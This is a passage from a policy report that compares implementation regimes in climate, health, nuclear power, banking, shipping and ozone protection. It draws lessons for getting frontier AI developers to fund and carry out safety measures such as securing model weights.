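A shortage of outside evaluators did not prevent any of the measures, because the companies could carry them out without an outside check. The shortage did make it harder for each company to know what its rivals were doing. OpenAI has started to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, to help developers compare their progress. Perplexity can help a rival judge a model's capabilities, but not the safeguards around it.

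Cases of inaction are even harder to find. A developer that considers a pause and rejects it has no reason to announce the decision, so the public cases probably make developers look more willing to carry out costly measures than they are. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises Anthropic for some costly decisions and finds others deeply disappointing. His later article adds that circumstances sometimes force Anthropic's decisions in ways that are not obvious, so even a costly decision may not have been a free choice. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, which may review decisions about whether a model can move to the next stage, should have some records of measures that managers postponed or refused.

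## How climate and health regimes identify enabling conditions for states

A company's internal records might explain why one safety measure stalled, but climate and health officials need a more general method because nearly 200 states with very different resources have to carry out the same agreements. The best-known methods come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, and the World Health Organization (WHO).

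### How the IPCC scores a climate measure

For its 2022 report on cutting emissions, the IPCC assessed each option, such as solar power or carbon capture, separately. It sorted the factors that might help or hinder each one into six feasibility dimensions, each with two to four indicators. Economic feasibility, for instance, covers costs and effects on employment and growth.

The experts gave each indicator a mark and listed the studies behind it. A plus means the indicator makes the option easier to carry out, and a minus means it makes the option harder. A ± means the evidence is mixed, for example when an option needs more land in some regions and less in others. Other marks are 0 for no effect, NA for not applicable, LE for limited evidence and NE for no evidence.

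The IPCC then converted the marks into points. A plus earns two enabling points, a minus earns two barrier points, and ± earns one of each. If a dimension has *n* indicators, of which *p* have a plus, *q* a minus and *m* a mixed mark, then

enablers = (2*p* + *m*) / 2*n* and barriers = (2*q* + *m*) / 2*n*.

The supplementary tables to the IPCC's *Chapter 6*, on energy systems, contain these marks for solar energy. The fractions follow from the formula.

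| Dimension | Marks for solar energy | Enablers | Barriers | Reasons for the mixed marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geophysical | Physical potential +, natural resources +, land use ± | 5/6 | 1/6 | Cities have little room |
| Environmental-ecological | Air pollution +, toxic waste ±, water +, biodiversity ± | 6/8 | 2/8 | Panels need proper recycling, and solar farms may harm protected areas |
| Technological | Simplicity +, scalability +, maturity + | 6/6 | 0 | None |
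| Economic | Costs +, employment and growth + | 4/4 | 0 | None |
| Socio-cultural | Public acceptance +, health and well-being +, distribution of costs and benefits ± | 5/6 | 1/6 | High upfront costs deter poorer households and countries |
| Institutional | Political acceptance ±, institutional capacity and coordination +, legal and administrative capacity + | 5/6 | 1/6 | Fossil fuel interests oppose it |

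Carbon capture scored much worse on technology. It received a minus for simplicity, because it needs infrastructure that many parties must coordinate, and another for maturity, because parts of the supply chain are not ready. Together with a mixed mark for scalability, these put its technological enablers at 1/6 and its barriers at 5/6. Governments therefore have engineering problems to solve if they want more carbon capture, whereas for solar power they should look at land, upfront costs and political opposition.

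Each mark covers the whole world, so the tables also explain how the assessment varies with place, scale and time. Solar energy has a plus for physical potential even though high latitudes get less sun. Small amounts of bioenergy can come from waste, but relying on it heavily may require a great deal of land. Some energy storage technologies are mature and others are at an early stage, so a mixed mark today could become a plus by 2050. An AI version of these tables would likewise have to specify which developer, by what date, and how widely the developer used its models.

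The marks depend heavily on judgment. Solar energy received a plus for legal and administrative capacity, with the comment that electricity markets need reform. Wind energy received a minus, with a reference to the same study and almost the same comment, which added only that the rules for assessing projects also need reform.

The formula also gives all indicators within a dimension equal weight. If two of three indicators have a plus and the third has a minus, the enablers come to 4/6, which looks encouraging even if the minus stands for a law that forbids the option. The method is therefore good at listing possible binding constraints but cannot identify the actual one.

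The IPCC left land use and industry out of its summary comparison because the options in those sectors were too varied. AI safety measures are also too varied to compare if they are grouped into categories as broad as "advanced information security". Categories this broad made the expert survey by Uuk and colleagues hard to interpret.

Several of the method's developers later applied it to six mitigation options. Steg, Veldstra and colleagues found in *A method to identify barriers to and enablers of implementing climate change mitigation options* (2022) that institutional factors held back many of them. Solar energy had the most enablers and only a few barriers.

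### Conditions that make many measures easier

The feasibility dimensions describe the obstacles to one option as they stand. In its 2018 report on limiting global warming to 1.5°C, the IPCC had asked a different question, namely what governments and others could change to make many options feasible at once. It discussed six enabling conditions:

- governance that connects local, national and international levels and includes companies and civil society
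- institutions with enough capacity to plan and carry out policies
- changes in behaviour and lifestyles
- technological innovation
- policy instruments, such as carbon prices and the removal of fossil fuel subsidies
- finance

The IPCC acknowledges that the two lists overlap. Innovation improves technological feasibility, for example, and stronger institutions improve institutional feasibility. But no enabling condition corresponds to the geophysical dimension, since governments cannot change physical limits such as hours of sunlight.

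The 2018 report also suggests that supplying one condition will not be enough. It estimated that the energy sector would need extra investment equal to about 1.5 per cent of the world's total fixed investment each year from 2016 to 2035, and concluded that good policy could reduce this need but not replace the money. It also found that a carbon price was unlikely to bring about the necessary changes unless governments combined it with other policies and compensated those it hurt. A shortage of institutions may therefore go unnoticed until there is money to spend.

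### Testing a whole plan

A plan may require too much too soon even if every option in it is feasible. A framework by Brutschin et al. (2021) tests whole scenarios, which are computer-generated paths to a climate target, by measuring how much each of 24 indicators has to change per decade. The indicators cover five dimensions, none of them environmental.

Each change is classed as plausible, best-case or unprecedented. A plausible change is in line with past trends and causes little concern. A best-case change has occurred only in the most favourable cases, and an unprecedented change goes beyond even those. In a hypothetical example, countries typically raise solar power's share of their electricity by 5 percentage points in a decade, and the fastest has raised it by 15. A scenario that needs a 10-point rise everywhere would then be best-case, and one that needs 30 points would be unprecedented.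 The IPCC used the same approach in its 2022 report and labelled the levels of concern low, medium and high.

When the researchers applied the framework to the scenarios in the 2018 report, institutional constraints caused much of the concern about feasibility. They also found that early action was more disruptive at first but avoided larger and more persistent problems later in the century. Brutschin and co-authors stress that the results are not a final judgment on feasibility, because unprecedented changes can still happen, as they do whenever a country sets a new record.

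This test is easy to apply to AI. Anthropic took about 20 months to put its safeguards against biological misuse into operation after promising them. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach a much harder goal, SL5, the top level of RAND's security scale, within six months of deciding to. Judging by that one case, six months would be unprecedented for a developer starting from nothing, so the developer would have to do most of the work before making the decision.

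### Protecting model weights, scored the IPCC's way

The six dimensions fit an AI measure less well. The table applies them to one such measure, protecting model weights against the most capable states. The marks are this report's own illustration, not a published assessment, and are based on the obstacles that RAND, Nevo, and Thiergart and colleagues describe.

| Dimension | Indicator | Mark | Reason |
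|---|---|---|---|
| Geophysical | All three | NA | No counterpart: a data centre needs land, power and materials whether or not it is secure |
| Environmental-ecological | All four | NA | No counterpart: guarding weights hardly affects pollution, water or wildlife |
| Technological | Simplicity | − | It takes an isolated network and eight layers of defence |
| | Scalability | ± | Small prototypes may be possible, but perhaps not secure links between distant sites |
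| | Maturity | − | Commercial chips do not resist physical attacks, and nobody can reliably detect poisoned data |
| Economic | Costs | ± | The largest developers could raise the money, but small ones could not |
| | Employment and growth | LE | It would slow the developer's research, but its effect on the wider economy is unknown |
| Socio-cultural | Public acceptance | LE | There is little evidence of what the public would accept |
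| | Health and well-being | NA | Preventing harm is the purpose of the measure, not a side effect |
| | Distribution | − | Strict vetting could exclude foreign staff, and the cost could exclude small developers |
| Institutional | Political acceptance | ± | Governments want to keep weights from rival states but also want fast progress |
| | Institutional capacity and coordination | − | Developers, chip makers and intelligence agencies would have to work together |
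| | Legal and administrative capacity | − | Thorough vetting may require classified contracts or a new law |

Eight of the 18 indicators have no counterpart. Technology and institutions both score 1/6 for enablers and 5/6 for barriers, the same as carbon capture. The equal scores don't show an important difference in timing. A vetting law would be of limited use until someone had built a facility worth guarding this way, while a finished design would still need vetted staff to run it.

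The table also has no indicators for some of the main obstacles to AI safety measures, including what rivals do and whether outsiders can check the result. The IPCC's energy tables cover similar problems only in comments on legal and administrative capacity. They give phasing out fossil fuels a minus there because of leakage, in which polluting activity moves to another country when one restricts emissions. They give carbon capture a mixed mark because it needs reliable monitoring and verification. For frontier developers, rivals' actions and verification are important enough to replace the two dimensions that have no counterpart.

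The criteria used for states also don't cover a company's motives. Political acceptance covers whether politicians support an option, but a company's managers can accept a safety measure in principle and still give the chips it needs to a product team. An assessor would need to see how the company had settled such conflicts before.

### Means of implementation in the Paris Agreement

Climate negotiators use the term "means of implementation" for three kinds of support that governments may lack: finance, technology development and transfer, and capacity-building. The Paris Agreement of 2015 covers them in three consecutive articles. Article 9 obliges developed countries to provide money to help developing countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change. Article 10 covers cooperation on technology, from early research to wider use. Under Article 11, efforts to build skills and institutions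 should focus especially on the countries with the least capacity and respond to each country's own needs.

Each country sets its own emissions target under the Paris Agreement, and many developing countries set two. In 2021 Morocco pledged to keep its 2030 emissions 18.3 per cent below the projected level on its own, and 45.5 per cent below with enough support. The difference shows how much of the reduction the government thinks depends on outside help, although a government that hopes for aid has a reason to set the unaided target low.

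Morocco will do more if others give it the means, which a fund could provide. Anthropic's promises are also conditional, but it will do more if its competitors are careful or far behind, and paying Anthropic would not make its competitors careful.

The Paris Agreement relies on help and openness rather than punishment. Its compliance committee must work in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" way, and countries report their emissions and the support they give or receive.

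Providing climate finance has itself been an implementation problem. In 2009 developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020, but they first did so in 2022, according to the OECD, which keeps the official count. In 2024 the parties set a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035.

Money also has to reach people who can use it. The IPCC's 2018 report found that countries' limited readiness to absorb funds was among the gaps that reduced the benefits of adaptation spending. It judged that developing countries needed financial and technological support to build capacity, and that public institutions, finance and innovation fell short in every country, including rich ones.

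Feasibility scores can help direct such support. *Feasibility of Climate Technology Options Across System Transitions*, from the Indian Institute for Human Settlements (IIHS), uses them to show where investment would make a technology easier to develop and transfer. But some of the barriers it describes, such as a lack of political will and subsidies for fossil fuels, are not shortages that a donor can fill.

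### Core capacities for health emergencies

The International Health Regulations bind 196 parties, nearly all of them states. Since 2007 they have required these parties to develop core capacities for detecting, assessing, reporting and responding to outbreaks. The duty extends from local clinics to the national ministry, and to designated ports and airports. Countries had five years to build these capacities and could ask for extensions. By late 2014, only about a third had told WHO they had finished.

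WHO at first relied on countries' self-reports. In 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, it introduced the voluntary Joint External Evaluation. A country first assesses itself, and then a team of foreign experts visits for about a week to discuss the evidence and agree on scores with national officials. The resulting report recommends priorities, which the country can turn into a budgeted plan and show to donors.

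The original version had 48 indicators in 19 areas, including laboratories, surveillance, vaccination and emergency operations. Evaluators scored each indicator from 1 to 5:

| Score | General meaning | Example: training in field epidemiology |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No capacity | No programme |
| 2 | Limited capacity | No programme at home, but staff train in another country |
| 3 | Developed capacity | Training at one of three levels (basic, intermediate or advanced) |
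| 4 | Demonstrated capacity | Training at two levels |
| 5 | Sustainable capacity | Training at all three levels, with lasting national funding |

Each level describes something an evaluator can look for, which leaves less room for judgment than the IPCC's marks do. A country must meet all the requirements of one level before it can reach the next, so a strength cannot make up for a weakness within an indicator. RAND's security levels work in a similar way.

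### Whether the scores predicted performance in the pandemic

About a hundred countries had been through an external evaluation when COVID-19 tested them. The scores turned out to be poor predictors.

Haider and colleagues (2020, *Epidemiology and Infection*) compared the scores with how quickly countries detected their first case and how many people had died by July 2020. How early a country found its first case depended mostly on its risk of importing the virus from China, and the scores explained little beyond that. The correlation between scores and recorded deaths per million was 0.37, so countries that looked better prepared tended to report more deaths. Once the researchers adjusted for the share of people over 65, the scores did not predict deaths.

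Part of the explanation is that countries with good laboratories find more of their COVID-19 deaths. Richer countries also have older populations and more international travel. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), Bollyky and colleagues corrected for several such differences in data from 177 countries up to September 2021. They still found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and rates of infection or death among the infected. Trust was a better predictor. They estimated that, if the relationship was causal, raising trust between people everywhere to at least the Danish level might have prevented about 40 per cent of infections, and doing the same for trust in government might have prevented 13 per cent.

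Other results are more favourable to preparedness scores. Jain and colleagues (2022) found that countries with higher external evaluation scores had fewer deaths from infectious diseases before the pandemic, though the relationship did not extend to COVID-19. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) studied the Global Health Security Index, a separate rating by non-governmental researchers. After correcting for unreported deaths and age, they found that countries with higher ratings had fewer excess deaths. Haider and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the index and the external evaluation, so external evaluation scores might also have predicted deaths better with the same corrections.

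The scores probably measure something useful, but not whether leaders will use the capacity they have or whether people will follow their advice. The United States ranked first in the 2019 index and later lost more than a million people to COVID-19. An evaluation that counted an AI developer's safety staff, tests and written procedures would have the same limitation, because managers could still overrule the staff. WHO supplements its scores with simulated emergencies and with reviews of how countries handled real ones. The pauses of 2026 offer similar evidence of how AI developers act under pressure.

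### Readiness scores for AI governance

Researchers have begun to score states' preparations for AI in much the same way. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators across six dimensions. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and researchers from China and the University of Cambridge led the project. They used public information up to 31 August 2026 on matters such as laws, institutions, technical standards and incident reporting.

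Most of the countries were fairly well prepared in their institutions and organisation. They were weaker in technical safety and evaluation, in verifying compliance, and in holding those responsible to account. On several indicators, including incident reporting and control over how companies deploy AI, fewer than 30 per cent of the countries (at most seven) had reasonably stable arrangements. According to the report, its results should not be treated as a ranking.

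These findings support the view that regulators lack capacity, since a country without a system for reporting incidents cannot easily learn from them. Like the scores that Jennifer Wang and colleagues gave to companies, the findings depend on public information. This is a weakness because a government may test models in secret, or publish an impressive policy that nobody carries out. The country scores are also too recent to have been compared with how countries handle a serious AI incident. The health scores had been in use for four years before the pandemic revealed their limits.

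The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) focuses more on help for poorer countries. It argues that differences in development and in the capacity to govern AI hinder cooperation, and proposes a global framework centred on the United Nations. It points to a General Assembly resolution on building AI capacity, a report by the UN Secretary-General on ways to pay for it through voluntary contributions, and a UNESCO readiness assessment. The 2026 report adds that countries should share evaluation tools, standard methods and case studies so that more countries can use them.

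Sharing of this kind could help a small regulator test the AI systems that people use in its country, but it would do little to secure model weights in California. The 2026 report recommends dividing responsibility according to who controls the models, and a company usually controls the most capable ones. A country's score can show whether its regulator could check such a company, but not whether the company has the method, staff and authority to protect its weights.

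### Who the parties are supposed to be

The climate and health regimes rest on the assumption that most member states, many of them poor, would keep their promises if they could, so helping them should lead them to comply. Chayes and Chayes made the same assumption about treaties in general, and the Montreal Protocol supported it by paying poorer countries to replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

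The assumption is reasonable for a country that cannot afford a disease laboratory. The pandemic showed that it holds less well for rich states, and IIHS's examples of political will and fossil fuel subsidies suggest that help has limits in climate policy too.

Frontier developers differ greatly from the typical member state of a climate or health regime. There are only a few of them, they compete for the same customers, and the largest are rich. In mid-2026, Anthropic alone held more in cash and short-term investments than the $100 billion a year that developed countries first promised developing countries in climate finance. It does not need a fund to pay for its safety tests, but governments may have to provide help that it cannot buy.

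## Which regimes fit a few large private companies

Companies must do most of the work of meeting international safety rules in nuclear power, banking, shipping and the manufacture of ozone-depleting chemicals. These industries have had rules about money, staff or missing methods for decades, and some of those rules suit a few rich AI developers better than aid for poor states does.

### Five tests of fit

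Copying a rule from another industry makes sense only if the companies in both industries are in a similar position. Five tests help to establish this:

- **How many actors are there?** A regulator can get to know ten companies individually. With ten thousand, it has to rely on certificates and spot checks.
- **Can they pay?** Companies that cannot pay need aid, more time or lighter duties. If they can pay, aid is a gift to their shareholders, and a duty to spend is more useful.
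- **Can outsiders inspect them?** Without inspection, nobody can distinguish a company that meets its duties from one that merely claims to.
- **Can one gain by defecting?** A company defects if it skips a measure while the others carry it out. If defecting is profitable, the regime needs penalties or a way to shut defectors out of the market.
- **Does the needed method exist?** A deadline can make a company install a known safeguard. If nobody has invented the safeguard, the rules must settle what the company may do in the meantime.

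The table gives rough answers to all five questions.

| Industry | Actors | Can they pay? | Can outsiders inspect? | Gain from defecting | Does the method exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | About 400 reactors in some 30 countries | Mostly | Yes, plants cannot move or hide | Small | Yes |
| Banking | About 30 globally important banks | Yes | Yes, supervisors can demand records | Moderate | Yes, but it is hard to fit into old systems |
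| Shipping | Thousands of companies | Some can | Yes, when ships are in port | Large | Yes |
| Ozone | A few dozen producers, nearly 200 states | Producers could, many states could not | Partly, through trade records and air samples | Large without trade limits | Not for every use in 1987 |
| Frontier AI | About five to ten developers | The largest can | Mostly only as far as developers allow | Small for filters, large for long delays | For some measures |

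### Nuclear power: money and staff for the life of a plant

The *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) is a treaty between states, with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as its secretariat. Under Article 11, each state must take appropriate steps to ensure that every nuclear installation has adequate money for safety and enough qualified staff throughout its life. This includes training and retraining the staff.

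The article sets separate requirements for money and staff, because a well-funded plant may still have nobody who can run its cooling system. It applies to each installation, so a company cannot make up for a neglected plant with a well-run one. A plant counts as an installation until workers have permanently removed the fuel and stored it safely, and the regulator has agreed to a dismantling plan. This means the duty continues after the plant stops earning money, and someone still has to pay for safety.

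"Adequate" is vague, and the convention leaves national regulators to define it precisely. Article 7 requires a licensing system that bars anyone from operating a plant without a licence and lets the regulator revoke licences. Article 8 requires the state to give its regulator enough authority, competence, money and staff, and to separate it from any body that promotes nuclear energy. A state that required plant owners to have adequate resources but underfunded its regulator would breach the convention.

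American law is more specific. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and the owner must give them the same immediate access as its regular employees. Altman promised outside evaluators similar access to OpenAI, but OpenAI, unlike a plant owner, could negotiate the terms down afterwards. The companies that the commission regulates pay most of its budget through compulsory fees.

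Article 6 covers old plants that may not meet modern standards. The state must ensure that their owners urgently make all reasonably practicable improvements. If a plant cannot be brought up to standard, the state should plan to shut it down as soon as practical, though it may consider energy needs and economic effects when setting the date. Anthropic's old promise to pause if its safeguards were not ready followed the same logic, but no regulator could enforce it.

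The convention is much weaker between states. Members review one another's reports in confidential debates at least every three years and settle disagreements through consultation. The treaty contains no penalties, and its preamble calls it an "incentive Convention". Pressure on companies comes mainly from national law.

An AI version of Article 11 would apply to each model for as long as anyone used it. A developer could meet this duty for a model on its own servers and retire the model when it no longer wanted to pay for monitoring. It could not do so for an open-weight model, because it cannot recall the copies.

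Two other differences limit the comparison. Article 18 requires technologies to be proven by experience or qualified by testing or analysis, and developers cannot yet show that their most capable models reliably stay within their instructions. Competition is also weaker in nuclear power. A developer that delays a model may lose customers to a more capable one, whereas a utility that closes a reactor for repairs does not give its rivals time to develop a better product.

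Mengesha adds that regimes such as nuclear safety built trust and learned from failures over decades. The IAEA has a standard vocabulary for classifying incidents, which helps people in different organisations understand one another quickly. AI regulators have less time to learn, and harms from AI fit less neatly into categories.

### Banking: why rich companies missed their deadline

Banking is the closest match to frontier AI in the number of companies and their wealth. Regulators keep a list of about 30 banks whose failure could damage the world economy. Each must fund itself with extra capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. The extra capital ranges from 1 to 3.5 per cent of a bank's risk-weighted assets, and is higher for banks whose failure would do more damage. At 2 per cent, a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets needs $20 billion of extra capital.

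Banks have an incentive to look less important than they are, for instance by shrinking some activities just before their reporting date. In October the Basel Committee (2026), a group of central banks and supervisors that writes international banking standards, published final amendments to curb this "window dressing". Similarly, if a law required AI developers to use a certain share of their compute for safety, and regulators measured that share in one week a year, developers could schedule safety experiments for that week. Anthropic's published share of 6 per cent came from a single sample week, though no law gave the company a reason to manipulate it.

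The most instructive banking rule concerns data. The 2008 financial crisis showed that large banks' computer systems were not good enough to manage risk properly. A bank might be unable to work out quickly how much it would lose, across all its subsidiaries, if a particular customer failed. In January 2013 the Basel Committee issued 14 principles, 11 of them for banks, on how to collect and report this data accurately, completely and on time. The first banks had three years to comply.

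Few banks fully complied with the Basel Committee's principles for risk data aggregation. According to A-Team Insight, a trade publication, the committee found only one fully compliant bank in 2017, three in 2018 and none in 2020. *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023), the committee's report using data from June 2022, found that two of 31 banks fully complied, seven years after the expected date. No principle had been fully adopted by every bank.

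This count makes the banks look worse than they were. Supervisors graded each bank from 1 to 4 on every principle, and most banks received a 3 or a 4. A 3 means that only minor work remains, but a single 3 keeps a bank out of the fully compliant group. Stricter inspections may also have exposed old faults. Even so, progress had almost stopped. *After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete* (Kutler, 2026) cites figures from the consultancy PwC showing that the average grade rose by only 0.03 between 2019 and 2022.

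No newer scores for the 31 banks have appeared. The Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026), a January newsletter, reported continuing trouble with old systems, fragmented responsibilities and too little attention from senior managers. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises a larger group of banks and still finds similar faults. It imposed new corrective measures on 78 banks in 2026, and risk data was among the main deficiencies, according to trend's *EZB*. The number of new measures fell by about half from the year before, though. Walker's *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (2026) reports that the ECB's latest review found cyber and information technology deficiencies at 92 per cent of lenders.

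Lack of money cannot explain why some of the world's richest companies failed for a decade, and since two banks complied, a method evidently existed. The Basel Committee offers several other reasons:

- **Low priority.** Many banks set up programmes to comply but underfunded them or made them too narrow. At certain banks, directors and senior managers paid little attention to data problems and so did not provide enough money or staff.
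- **Old systems.** Several banks relied on a patchwork of old software and manual work, with different definitions of the same data in different departments. Replacing one system affected many others, and some banks underestimated how closely the projects depended on one another.
- **A moving target.** Banks changed their businesses, and many widened their programmes to cover more subsidiaries and new kinds of risk, which pushed the finishing date back.
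- **Weak consequences.** Some countries never made the principles law. In 2023 the committee was still urging supervisors to consider stronger measures, such as higher capital requirements, limits on payments to shareholders, and fines.

A-Team Insight also lists talent shortages and poor succession planning as causes. Competition is a less convincing explanation, because the principles covered all the large banks and better data would help the bank that paid for it. The committee does not estimate how much each cause contributed. Low priority seems to have made the others worse, because a bank that starts late and spends too little has to fit new controls into systems that grow more complicated every year.

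Frontier developers are in a better position because their systems are newer. In 2026, OpenAI rebuilt parts of its training systems within weeks. The same work could take much longer after ten years of acquisitions and accumulated software, so lawmakers who want a control built into training systems have a reason to require it early.

The banks also show why the form of a penalty matters. In November 2025 the ECB penalised a bank for failing to complete a climate risk assessment within four months. Jones Day's *ECB Climate-Related Enforcement* (2026) explains that such penalties grow every day until the bank complies, for up to six months. The legal maximum per day is 5 per cent of the bank's average daily turnover. On Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, that would be about $9 million a day, or roughly $1.7 billion over six months, compared with California's maximum of $1 million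 per violation. A daily penalty also gives a late company a reason to finish quickly, which a single fine does not.

### Shipping: someone who can demand resources

In March 1987 the British ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Captains had asked the company for lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed. Such lights already existed and cost very little, but the managers who controlled the money dismissed the idea. Within days of the disaster, the company fitted the lights to its other ships.

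The disaster helped lead to the International Safety Management Code, which governments made compulsory for the first types of ship in 1998. Every shipping company must appoint a "designated person" on land with direct access to the highest level of management. This person monitors safety on each ship and ensures that the ship gets adequate resources and support from the shore. The company must give the designated person the means to do the job, provide qualified crews, and make clear that the captain has overriding authority over safety decisions.

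An AI developer could appoint someone with a similar role. When OpenAI's Superalignment team could not get the chips it wanted, a designated person with a legal duty to see that the team had adequate resources could have taken the matter to the board. Schuett's internal auditors would mainly report such shortages afterwards, while a designated person is responsible for preventing them. The board could still reject a request for more resources.

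The shipping industry resembles frontier AI much less than banking does. It has thousands of companies, many of them small, and an owner that neglects maintenance can charge less than its competitors. Owners can also choose where to register a ship, and some choose a country with lax inspectors. Governments often delegate the inspections to private organisations that the shipowners pay, which creates the same conflict of interest as when an AI developer pays its own evaluator.

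Port inspections partly correct for this. Officials can inspect any foreign-registered ship that enters and detain it if it is unsafe or lacks valid safety certificates. A government can use access to its market in much the same way, as the European Union does when it applies the AI Act to foreign developers that sell there. This works less well for a model that a company uses only for its own research, because that model may never enter the market.

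### Ozone: expert panels and exemptions that expire

The 1987 Montreal Protocol restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and many industrial processes. A few dozen companies made them. The largest, DuPont of the United States, produced about a quarter of the world's supply and could afford to develop alternatives.

When governments signed the treaty, industry still lacked good substitutes for some uses, partly for commercial reasons. DuPont had largely shelved its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, when further regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it when a treaty became more likely. Some AI safety methods may also be missing because of weak incentives. For example, manufacturers have had little commercial reason to design chips that resist physical attacks.

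The treaty's members rely on a Technology and Economic Assessment Panel to find out which substitutes are ready. Its experts, many of whom come from industry, examine each use of a chemical separately. They may conclude that a replacement works in refrigerators but not yet in asthma inhalers. A company's claim that a change is impossible is therefore not enough to settle the question.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international commission to build agreement about the opportunities and risks of AI. One of the models it draws on is the ozone regime's scientific panel, which studies the ozone layer. The regime's technology panel is a better model for assessing what developers can implement. An AI equivalent could report every six months on whether a method exists for a measure such as SL4 security, what it costs and who has used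 it.

Such a panel would need rules on conflicts of interest, because most people who understand frontier models work for developers or hope to. It would also need information about unreleased models. Ho and colleagues warn that even an international safety research project might struggle to get adequate access to models.

The panel's findings matter because the treaty allows exemptions. Under a 1992 decision by its members, a use of CFCs counts as essential only if it has no technically and economically feasible substitute and is either necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society. The user must also take all economically feasible steps to reduce emissions and draw on existing stocks first. Members approve limited quantities for particular years. Asthma inhalers qualified until manufacturers had replaced the propellant.

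Under the rules for methyl bromide, a pesticide, a country that wants an exemption must also show that someone is making an appropriate effort to develop alternatives and get them approved. Exempt use in the United States fell from more than 9,000 tonnes in 2005 to less than 300 tonnes in 2016.

An exemption of this kind could have given Anthropic an alternative to dropping its old promise. Under an ozone-style rule, the security requirement would have remained in force, and Anthropic would have applied for an exemption. It would have had to show that no feasible method existed, describe its research to develop one, and limit the danger in the meantime, for instance by keeping the model off the internet. The exemption would have ended after six or twelve months unless the panel found that there was still no feasible method.

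This design is riskier for AI than for CFCs. A few exemptions could not ruin the treaty because a small quantity of CFCs does little damage, but the theft of even one set of model weights could be irreversible. Regulators should therefore exempt a developer only if other protections can keep the remaining danger acceptable. Otherwise, the developer should not train or use the model, just as the owner of a nuclear plant that cannot be made safe should close it.

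The Montreal Protocol also discourages defection by barring its members from buying the controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty. A country that stayed out in order to sell CFCs would therefore lose most of its customers. Cheating can sometimes be detected from a distance. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen, and air samples from Korea and Japan later helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China. Air sampling cannot detect a hidden AI training run, but large data centres and their electricity use are hard to conceal.

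The treaty's best-known feature, its Multilateral Fund, is the least useful for frontier AI. Rich countries pay into the fund, which has provided more than $4 billion since 1991 to cover developing countries' extra costs of complying. A similar fund could help small developers and poor countries' regulators. But paying Anthropic or OpenAI to test their models would mostly replace money they could spend themselves, and they might learn to delay testing until someone offered a subsidy.

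### A duty to provide resources

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, already contains a duty much like those in nuclear power and shipping. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter promise to define who is responsible for managing systemic risk at every level of the organisation. Their management bodies must oversee the allocation of suitable resources to those people.

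| Rule | Who must provide the resources | What they include | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Nuclear Safety, Article 11 | The state must ensure them for each plant | Money and qualified staff | The national regulator, with reviews by other states |
| International Safety Management Code | The shipping company | Support from the shore, qualified crews and means for the designated person | The country of registration and foreign ports |
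| EU Code of Practice | The developer, under its management body | Staff, money, information and compute | The EU's AI Office |

The Code is the only one of the three that mentions compute. It also lists access to information, which matters because a safety team cannot investigate a training run if other departments withhold the details.

The duty is enforceable only indirectly. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused. A company that does not follow the Code must show another way that it complies with the AI Act. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the Act up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover. For a company that earned as much all year as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

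The Code's weakest point is that it requires "appropriate" resources for the risks, and the developer is the first to judge what is appropriate. Banks had programmes, committees and timetables for their data principles, but many of the programmes were still underfunded. The AI Office could learn more from records of compute requests that managers refused than from formal arrangements like these. A fixed minimum share of compute would be easier to check, but it would reward companies for labelling ordinary research as safety work.

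### Whether a small number of companies is easier to regulate

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that regulation is practical because only a few companies build the most capable systems, so the government can follow their work without a massive near-term increase in its capacity. These companies also tend to have the most money and the largest market share, so their practices are likely to become the standard for others. New dangers will probably appear at these companies first, which gives the government a preview of what many more people will soon be able to do.

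Ball would therefore regulate companies rather than individual models. Developers update their models almost weekly, and any fixed threshold for a frontier model eventually covers small companies that may be unable to comply. A rule for the company can also cover its internal models, research practices and security. Similarly, the capital surcharge for important banks depends on the whole bank rather than any one loan.

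The argument is strong on whom to regulate. A regulator does not need thousands of inspectors to find five or ten developers, and six people can learn a good deal about one of them, as Apollo's team at OpenAI was meant to do. The argument is weaker on whether the companies will comply. Banking supervisors had about 30 companies to watch, legal access to their records and experienced staff, yet most of the banks missed the deadline by years. Having so few banks to watch helped supervisors see exactly which ones were failing, but it did not get the banks to fix the problem.

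A few companies can also be powerful, and Ball acknowledges that frontier developers could gain great influence over politics and regulation. Companies often shape rules in their own interest without any corruption, particularly in technical fields where the regulator knows less than they do and has to defer to them. If only five companies understand the newest models, a regulator has few others to ask for a second opinion. It may also hesitate to suspend a company whose models hospitals, banks and the armed forces use every day.

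Ball does not conclude from these dangers that a strong public regulator is needed. He expects a central AI agency to attract lobbying from every profession that AI threatens, adopt new technology slowly and receive too little money. He cites the American office that enforces export controls on AI chips, which lacked funds and relied on outdated computer systems despite bipartisan support for its mission.

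Ball would instead let the government authorise several private bodies to oversee developers. Developers that chose to join would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. The private bodies could also pass safety information between rivals, who might break competition law by exchanging it directly. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, which has a similar plan.

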